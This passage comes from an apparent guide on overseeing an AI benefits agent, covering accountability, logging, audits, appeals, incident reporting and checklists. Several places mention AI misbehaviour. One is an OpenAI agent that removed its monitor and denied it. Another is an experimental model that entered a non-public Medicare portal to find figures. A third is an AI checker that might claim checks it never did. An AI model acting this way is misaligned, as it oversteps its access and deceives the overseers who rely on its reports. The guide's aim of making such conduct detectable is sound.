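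Without such rules, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the mistake. The researcher M. C. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine and she misses it, people blame her, while the companies that supplied the system disclaim responsibility.

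Experiments suggest this tendency is quite general. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, gave 1,801 people scenarios in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake with a loan. Participants held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This held even when they imagined being that team member themselves, probably because they saw the AI as less autonomous and so saw the human as the one who could have acted differently.

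The team members in those scenarios did identical work, unlike the caseworkers. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer case, in which an AI system limited what people overseeing a task could do. Participants had six, four, two or only one intervention available. Those with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. The office therefore can't expect people to notice by themselves that a caseworker had little choice.

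Instead, it writes a rule that a caseworker is responsible for an approval only if the log shows that she had the documents on her screen, enough time to read them and the power to reject the proposal. If any of these was missing, the head of benefits is responsible. The rule therefore protects the two caseworkers who saw only an average of €2,300, but not one who had the payslips and ten minutes to read them and approved the suspension in four seconds.

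### What to log

That rule can work only if the log records what the caseworkers saw.

| What to log | Entry for the suspended payment | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The three payslips, each with a digital fingerprint | Did the agent receive the right documents? |
| Versions | The model version and the exact instructions in force | Did the mistake begin with the update? |
| Tool calls | The request to suspend, with its date and amount, and the payment system's reply | What did the agent do, as opposed to propose? |
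| Approvals | Who approved, when, after how long, and what the screen showed | Could the caseworkers have noticed? |
| Overrides and stops | None | Did anyone object? |
| Final outcome | No payment on the 1st, letter posted the same day | What happened to the tenant? |

The log also has to contain the agent's output, because running the case again may not reproduce it. A model may give a different answer the second time, or the vendor may have replaced the model.

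The entries should come from the mail, payment and login systems wherever possible. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's explanation of its own conduct is constructed after the event, and that regulators should rely solely on records that the surrounding infrastructure captured at the time. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor then denied doing so, which is a good reason to take this argument seriously. But payment records can't show why the agent confused totals with monthly pay, and its written reasoning may still give an engineer a lead on the cause.

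### What Article 12 and the draft standards ask

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes, and let both the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the vendor of a benefits agent has to work out which events to log.

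The European and international drafts go into more detail, though both may still change. CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition isn't written for the tenant. A log could meet it without showing who approved her suspension or whether the suspension was right, so the office needs its own list.

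ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, says a log entry can contain the time, source, event type (such as a user's override), data and severity. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, so the office reviews its list after three months and then yearly.

The same draft requires technical documentation to justify, where applicable, the criteria for choosing which events to log and the accuracy of the clocks. The documentation must also specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log. The office tests this on a copy of the live system by filling the log's storage while the agent is working. The agent passes if it can no longer send letters or propose suspensions, because any actions it took during the failure would go unrecorded.

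### Privacy, and how long to keep the log

A complete log of this kind also holds a second copy of information about tenants' wages, illnesses and family troubles, and it records how fast each caseworker works. ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to consider the different users and purposes of logged information when protecting it. For example, an engineer tracing a fault in the benefits office needs the model version and the misread figure, but not the tenant's name.

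The office keeps the payslips in the case file and puts only a reference and a fingerprint in the log. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Names are in a separate table that only the appeals staff and the auditor can open, and the system records each time they do. If someone deletes the case file before the log, the reference points to a file that no longer exists, so the two need the same deletion date.

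The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. That is too short for the office, because a tenant who receives too little may not find out until her yearly review, twelve months later. If she then has three months to appeal and the appeal takes six, someone may need the log 21 months after the decision. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft similarly requires logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The office keeps its log for two years, or until an open appeal ends, and then deletes it.

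### Ten decisions from the log alone

To find out whether the log is any good, the office gives it to someone who has never worked with the agent, such as an auditor from another city department. She draws ten decisions at random and may not ask the team anything. For each, she writes down:

- which documents the agent read, and under which model version and instructions
- what it proposed and what it did
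- who approved or changed the proposal, and what that person could see
- what reached the applicant, and when

Another colleague compares her account with the case file, the payment system and the outgoing mail. The item passes only if all ten accounts are complete and correct. If it fails, the agent loses permission for the type of action she couldn't reconstruct, and gets it back when the vendor has repaired the log.

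Checking ten cases is enough to detect a bad log. If one decision in five cannot be reconstructed, the auditor has an 89% chance of finding at least one. But ten successes don't show that a log is excellent, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Once a year the office checks 59 cases, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above 5% if all of them can be reconstructed.

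How the office selects cases matters as much as how many it selects. The agent drafts 400 decisions a day and proposes few suspensions, so a simple random sample would probably contain none. The auditor therefore selects ten refusals, ten letters and ten suspensions. She selects them herself because the team might otherwise choose only cases that were handled well.

### Appeals, and what Air Canada left out

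*Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive an explanation but have no reviewer to turn to and no remedy. A dispute between an airline and a passenger shows how this can happen even after the airline has admitted its mistake.

*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that a passenger named Moffatt relied on incorrect fare information from Air Canada's chatbot when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and that the airline refused him a partial refund. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then sued.

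Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: an organisation can correct the error, compensate the person, sanction those responsible, or prevent the failure from happening again. Air Canada offered something like the fourth, which would help later passengers but gave Moffatt nothing. This helps to explain why he wasn't satisfied.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided the case in February 2024. It understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024) and said it should be obvious to the airline that it was responsible for the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

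The Canadian tribunal's ruling on a small claim about an airline ticket doesn't bind a European benefits office, but its reasoning fits the tenant's case well, because she deals with the office and cannot tell whose software misread her payslips.

The office tests its appeals process with ten volunteers, each playing a tenant whose payment was wrongly suspended. Some phone, some write, one comes to the counter, and one asks a neighbour to complain for her. The office measures the time to correction from when a volunteer first objects until the money arrives in a test account. If it measured only from when someone registered the appeal, a letter could lie in a tray for a week without affecting the result. All ten volunteers have to receive the money within one working day, because an average could hide a three-week wait.

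The caseworker who decides the appeal works from the original documents, without using the agent. Otherwise the system that made the mistake may also review the appeal, and it will probably read the same total from the same payslip and confirm the suspension.

One successful appeal may also reveal a mistake in other cases. Suppose the agent misread the payslips of 60 tenants after the update, and six of them appealed. If the office corrects only those six cases, the other 54 tenants, who may have assumed that the letter was right, still don't get their money. The office therefore has a second test. A tester hides twenty decisions with the same fault in the test data, then reports another one. The team has one working day to find all twenty using the log.

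A process may need correcting even when nobody is at fault. Cranefield and Oren note that a tribunal may clear a contractor who followed every safety rule and still recommend new precautions. Similarly, the two caseworkers did nothing wrong, but the approval screen has to change. Cranefield and Oren also warn that organisations tend to respond to each failure with more paperwork for everyone. In this case, a third signature would only have slowed the queue, whereas adding the payslips to the screen would have prevented the mistake.

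### Reporting incidents: the Medicare breach

The company that built a system sometimes discovers a failure long before anyone affected could complain. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one such case from June 2026, when the company was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it had difficulty finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

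Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
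| From the email to the moment when staff noticed it | About 36 hours |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator knew | Nine days |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, so it had records of the agent's actions all along. But for almost two months those records were no help in protecting anyone, because no alert had drawn attention to them. The company then sent its report to an address for security tips from the public, where Services Australia found it during a daily inbox check.

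The first report was also incomplete. The email mentioned no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement that Gibson quotes lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Waiting for a perfect report would have meant an even longer delay, so it is better to report early, mark what is uncertain and send corrections, keeping every version.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, which is less firm than the headline of a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate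 AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

The benefits office requires incident reporting by contract rather than waiting for a law. The vendor has 24 hours to report any suspected incident by phone to a named person, who must confirm that she understood it. An incident is any case where the agent acted outside its permissions, a tenant missed her rent because of a mistake, or the same fault appeared in three cases. Twice a year, on a weekend, a tester plants a harmless forbidden action in the agent's log at the vendor. The checklist item passes if the head of benefits hears about it within 24 hours of the planted entry. Measuring from when the vendor noticed would leave out the longest delay in the Australian case.

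### What outside checks can confirm

Liability law is one outside check on vendors, because it can make them pay for the damage they cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court will presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't produce evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost private data. A missed rent payment is a purely financial loss, so the tenant would have to rely on the office's own remedy or on other national law.

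ISO/IEC's draft defines an audit as an independent, documented process of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. An auditor of the benefits office could confirm that the log is intact, that she reconstructed her sample, and that the head of benefits withdrew a permission when asked. She couldn't confirm that the criteria were right or that the next version of the model will behave like this one.

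The auditor also cannot vouch for events that left no record. If the log contains thirty appeals and the office answered all of them in time, the checklist item passes, even if someone at the counter sent another tenant home without writing anything down. To find that tenant, the auditor would have to phone people whose payments the office had suspended and ask whether they had tried to object.

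## Using the checklist in a team, and whether checklists change what teams do

The benefits office has tests for stopping its agent, catching the agent's mistakes, explaining refusals and repaying tenants. But a busy team could leave all the tests until the week before a release, or let the engineer who built the approval screen decide whether the screen passed. The office therefore agrees on a procedure before testing begins.

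### Fitting the list into existing work

The office spends an afternoon on the draft list with two caseworkers, a tester, an engineer from the vendor and a member of a tenants' group. They stick notes on items they would change and coloured dots on items that would be hard to carry out, a method Madaio and colleagues used to develop their fairness checklist. A caseworker puts a dot on the requirement to open every document behind a refusal. Each scan takes forty seconds to load, so a file with six documents takes four of her ten minutes. The item stays, but the vendor has to make the software load the scans in advance.

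Anyone at the session may reword an item. If the group drops one, it stays on the page, crossed out, with the reason beside it. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that adapted a form it had filled in for one dataset to use with another it believed was similar. The first version lacked sections that mattered a great deal for the second dataset, and nobody put them back.

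The office then attaches the checklist items to existing steps. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They conclude that this kind of work lasts longer as part of a team's ordinary reviews than as a separate task, which people drop under pressure.

| Existing step | Items due | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the contract | The vendor's test reports and its promise to announce updates | An auditor from another city department |
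| First version on the test system | Permissions, excluded decisions, stopping, overriding, undoing | A tester from the city's IT department |
| Trial letters to volunteers | Explanations and appeals | The same tester |
| Release meeting | Every item that can block the release | The head of benefits, using the tester's findings |
| Monthly management meeting | Catch rate, audit results, incidents | The auditor |

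The vendor's engineer may run a test, but the tester reads the logs herself and marks the item "pass", "fail" or "no evidence". "No evidence" blocks a release just as "fail" does, because otherwise skipping a test would be the easiest way to avoid failing it.

A pass applies only to the version the office tested. When the office changes the model, it reopens every item that depends on the model's behaviour. When it changes the mail system, it reopens only the items on stopping and overriding. After an incident, it reopens the item that should have prevented the incident, even if that item passed last month.

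Retesting takes time, which limits how often the vendor can change the model. The catch-rate test takes three months at five seeded errors a day, so the office would never finish one if the vendor replaced the model every two months. The office's contract allows two new models a year. The vendor may install security fixes at any time, and the office then repeats only the tests that take a day or two.

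### A release meeting with a failed item

In January the vendor offers version 4.3 of the agent. It misreads 8 of the office's 200 handwritten income statements, while version 4.2 misreads 26, and the caseworkers want it.

The head of benefits chairs the release meeting and makes the decision. The tester speaks first and starts with the failures, before the vendor's engineer shows what the new version does well. Version 4.3 has failed one checklist item, a test on forty cases that the agent must never handle, such as disability claims. Version 4.2 had passed this test, but version 4.3 drafted decisions in three of the cases. All three were among the eight cases in which only a handwritten letter mentioned the applicant's disability.

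| Option | What the office would do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault first | Wait about three weeks for a repair, then test again | Version 4.2 goes on misreading handwriting, and the repair may not work |
| Narrow the use | Release version 4.3, but send files with handwritten letters to a caseworker without a draft | Twelve files a day, which take a caseworker and a half to decide by hand |
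| Delay | Keep version 4.2 until the next version in July | About two wrong refusals a month for six months |
| Accept the risk in writing | Release version 4.3 for all files | Around twenty disability claims a year receive a draft |

The last figure assumes that one application a week mentions a disability only in handwriting, and that the agent misses three in eight of those. That rate comes from only eight cases, so the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 36 a year. The head of benefits can't accept this risk, because the director decided that the agent must never handle disability claims, and only the director can change that.

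They choose to narrow the use, and the tester first confirms that the software finds the handwritten letters. The record of the meeting reads:

> Version 4.3 drafted decisions in 3 of 40 cases that it must not handle. We will release it on 1 February, but files with handwritten letters will go to a caseworker without a draft. The vendor will repair the fault, and the tester will check the repair on 59 new cases with handwritten letters. If the repair has not passed by 31 March, we will return to version 4.2. One caseworker disagreed because the extra work will lengthen the queue just before rents are due. The head of benefits made this decision.

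The tester needs new cases because the vendor has now seen the old ones. If all 59 pass, the office can rule out a failure rate above 5%. The temporary restriction also needs a date, because a restriction without one tends to become permanent, or to disappear when somebody forgets why it was there.

### What AI developers wanted from a checklist

At that meeting, the tester didn't have to persuade anyone that disability claims deserve special care, because that was already on the list. Many of the 48 practitioners in the 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues had no such support. The 48 came from 12 technology companies and worked on products in areas such as healthcare, finance and advertising. The researchers began with 14 interviews and a draft list for six stages of development, from the first idea to the running system. They revised the draft after a first round of workshops. In a second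 round, participants commented on the new version and on storyboards of how a team might use it, and some drew their own storyboards.

Participants often said that fairness work happened only if an individual pushed for it. One said that without a formal checkpoint, a person could raise a problem only by being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Others feared for their careers. They hoped that a checklist would let someone object without becoming known as a troublemaker, and several compared it to a "big red button" in software security. One participant had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users, where teams had once released products despite known problems but now "definitely block shipping".

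They also wanted practical help, such as forms with one or two answers filled in as examples, and a manager who would adapt the general list to the product. Many thought none of this would work unless senior managers made fairness a priority. One participant had to justify her team's time by its performance figures, and she might get no credit for fairness work because it didn't change those figures.

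The participants' main fear was that a checklist would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure. One recalled colleagues who believed that completing a security checklist made them safe: "And they were not good." Participants also expected it to be especially difficult to get the views of affected people and to monitor fairness after release. The benefits office relies heavily on both, which is why it pays its volunteers and gives the auditor time for the monthly checks.

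Madaio and colleagues had not yet tried the finished list with working teams, so the study records what people hoped and feared. In the 2024 follow-up, Madaio and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt it to their own systems. Six had used a checklist at work, and three of those had used this one. Adapting the list took a lot of coordination and negotiation, which colleagues and employers undervalued. The process could also help a team agree on what it meant by fairness, though it raised disputes about who owned it. The benefits office can avoid some of these problems by counting the afternoon session as working time and naming the head of benefits as the list's owner.

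### Cockpits and operating theatres

Aviation has used checklists for much longer. Madaio and colleagues recount that crews' misuse of checklists in several airline crashes in the 1980s led to a research programme on the problem. Aircraft manufacturers had written many of the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought another check covered the same thing, and so missed critical actions. The researchers recommended adapting the lists to each airline and agreeing on how to use them, for example by having the co-pilot read each item aloud and the pilot confirm that it is done.

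The evidence from surgery is mixed. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported large falls in deaths and complications after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. In 2014, a study of hospitals in Ontario found no significant change after the checklist became mandatory there.

The way hospitals introduced the list could explain much of the difference. The eight hospitals had joined a research project, whereas those in Ontario had to comply with a rule. Surgeons in some hospitals at first refused to use such lists. A review by Borchard and colleagues, which Madaio and colleagues cite, found that success depended on matching the checklist to people's roles and giving staff a say in how it was introduced. Under a mandate, a hospital can report that staff completed the list at every operation even if they rushed through it while preparing the patient.

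But the 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. The researchers compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements, or the extra attention that comes with a study, could explain part of the fall. Ontario's hospitals may have had fewer preventable deaths to begin with, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small benefit. The two studies alone can't settle which explanation matters most, but they are a good reason for the benefits office not to judge its list by how many items people have completed.

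Much of the work on AI needs discussion more than reminders, so AI teams may find a closer model in the lists that structural engineers use to bring the right people together. There is little research on whether those lists work, perhaps because a building's faults can take decades to appear.

### The thin evidence for AI

Evidence about AI teams is weaker still. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two used controlled experiments, and the review doesn't report what they tested. So a manager can learn from most of this research what practitioners say about their work, but not whether a checklist made any system safer. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI that make predictions, and researchers have often evaluated new tools without the deadlines and budgets of real projects.

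The review finds that since about 2023, more companies have made checklists and internal audits mandatory and appointed people to run them. But more than 120 of the studies mention a lack of organisational support, and some practitioners feared that shortages of time and staff would turn their procedures into box-ticking.

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training, but most data scientists ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its forms afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. The study covers a single organisation, but one that already had the kind of guidance other companies say they lack.

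Nahar and colleagues then tried to make people care about the task. In a controlled study, 29 practitioners looked for ways AI systems could cause harm, with the help of AI-written stories. In one story, software schedules lift repairs by how often people use each lift, so it neglects a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and he is trapped in it for hours. People who read surprising, concrete stories like this spent ten times as long on the task as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The study didn't test whether they later changed a system. Still, the benefits office could easily open its adaptation session with the story of the tenant who lost her rent support because the agent mistook running totals for monthly pay.

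The office could also test its own checklist by giving it to one of two similar teams that use the agent six months before the other. During those six months, the auditor would compare how many wrong decisions each team sends out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, she would need about 2,300 audited decisions from each team. At 20 a day per team, that takes more than five months, during which the vendor may want to change the model. Few companies would wait that long, which may partly explain why controlled studies are rare.

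### Checklists written for coding agents

Some developers now write their rules for AI agents to read. Many projects keep configuration files with instructions for coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change software. The benefits vendor's engineers may well use such files when they build the approval screen.

Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 projects and picked out six examples. One file contains the instruction to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which gives the agent almost nothing specific to do. Another lists five names from different cultures, with an instruction to check whether outcomes differ when the qualifications are the same. The second instruction is a test that the software can fail. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be to run the same payslips under five surnames.

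In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied the practice on a much larger scale. They used two language models to classify 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public projects, and checked samples by hand. About 39% of the files contained rules that matched an ethical principle, although some of these may just have been good engineering practice.

In a sample of 95 files with rules on accountability, 57 required human approval before the agent acted, but only 15 called for anyone to review its output. A developer could satisfy an approval rule without examining the change. The files also contained little about people outside the project. Of the 93 files on fairness that the researchers read closely, most dealt with translation or accessibility. None mentioned discrimination, so a vendor could follow rules like these and still build an agent that treats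 some applicants worse than others.

No one has yet tested whether coding agents obey the rules. Nearly all the rules were only instructions in ordinary language, so Gao and colleagues recommend also using permission settings and small programs that run automatically, for example to stop the agent from reading a file of passwords. One project's developers blocked a command that deletes unsaved work after losing work that way several times. The benefits office can ask its vendor which rules are enforced this way and which are only written down.

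### Checklists that an AI fills in

A developer can also ask an AI model to complete the checklist. The history of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, suggests why people would want to. In 2020 the conference began to require authors to discuss their research's possible effects on society, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024). A later analysis found these statements patchy in quality at best. In 2021 the organisers relaxed the requirement and put a question about harmful effects into a broader checklist for papers.

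An author who struggled with that question in 2021 can now get a fluent answer from a language model in seconds. If the question was meant to make her think about harm, she may have skipped that thinking. The benefits office has the same problem with discussion questions such as "Who would find it hardest to complain?" A model could produce a plausible answer, but only someone who talks to applicants would know about the ones without a phone.

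AI is more useful for checking evidence. It could search thousands of log entries for a stop trial that nobody recorded, or notice that a test report refers to version 4.2 when the office is about to release 4.3. But it could also claim to have done a check that it never did. Some of the files that Gao and colleagues studied forbid agents to do this, so their developers evidently think it could happen.

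The office therefore tests the AI assistant before relying on it. The tester prepares 60 evidence files and damages 30 of them, for example by deleting a log or changing a version number. The assistant has to find all 30 and point to the exact entry in each. Even if it does, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%, so a person still decides whether each item has passed and opens the evidence for every item that can block a release.

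### Box-ticking, cover and the standing to object

Critics charge that checklists reduce ethics to filling in forms, and that organisations use the forms to protect themselves. Deng and colleagues relate this to legal research on "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up procedures that satisfy a regulator but changes little else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by expanding personnel departments and procedures, which courts could treat as evidence of good faith even where the treatment of employees had not improved. Similarly, a signed checklist might help the benefits office defend itself against a tenant whom its agent had wrongly refused.

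One argument for a checklist is that without it, the person who objects bears the consequences. A junior caseworker takes a smaller risk by saying "this item has failed" than by saying "I think this agent is dangerous". Participants in Madaio and colleagues' 2020 study wanted a checklist for this reason. The study also cites research from medicine that offers some support. Nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

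Both sides can be right about the same list, and much depends on whether a failed check has consequences. If managers release the system anyway, the caseworker has taken a risk for nothing, though the organisation can still show a court the completed form. Some companies have set up boards to review their AI systems, but according to Deng and colleagues such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority. If a failed check can stop a release, people who want the release will press the tester to record a pass. The office therefore borrows its tester from another department, whose manager has no interest in the launch date.

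The office also sends the city council the record of every release meeting, including failed items, accepted risks and objections. A head of benefits can still overrule a caseworker, but the council will see both names. If no item fails for a year, the auditor writes harder tests, because a vendor that has delivered two new models is unlikely to have got everything right both times.
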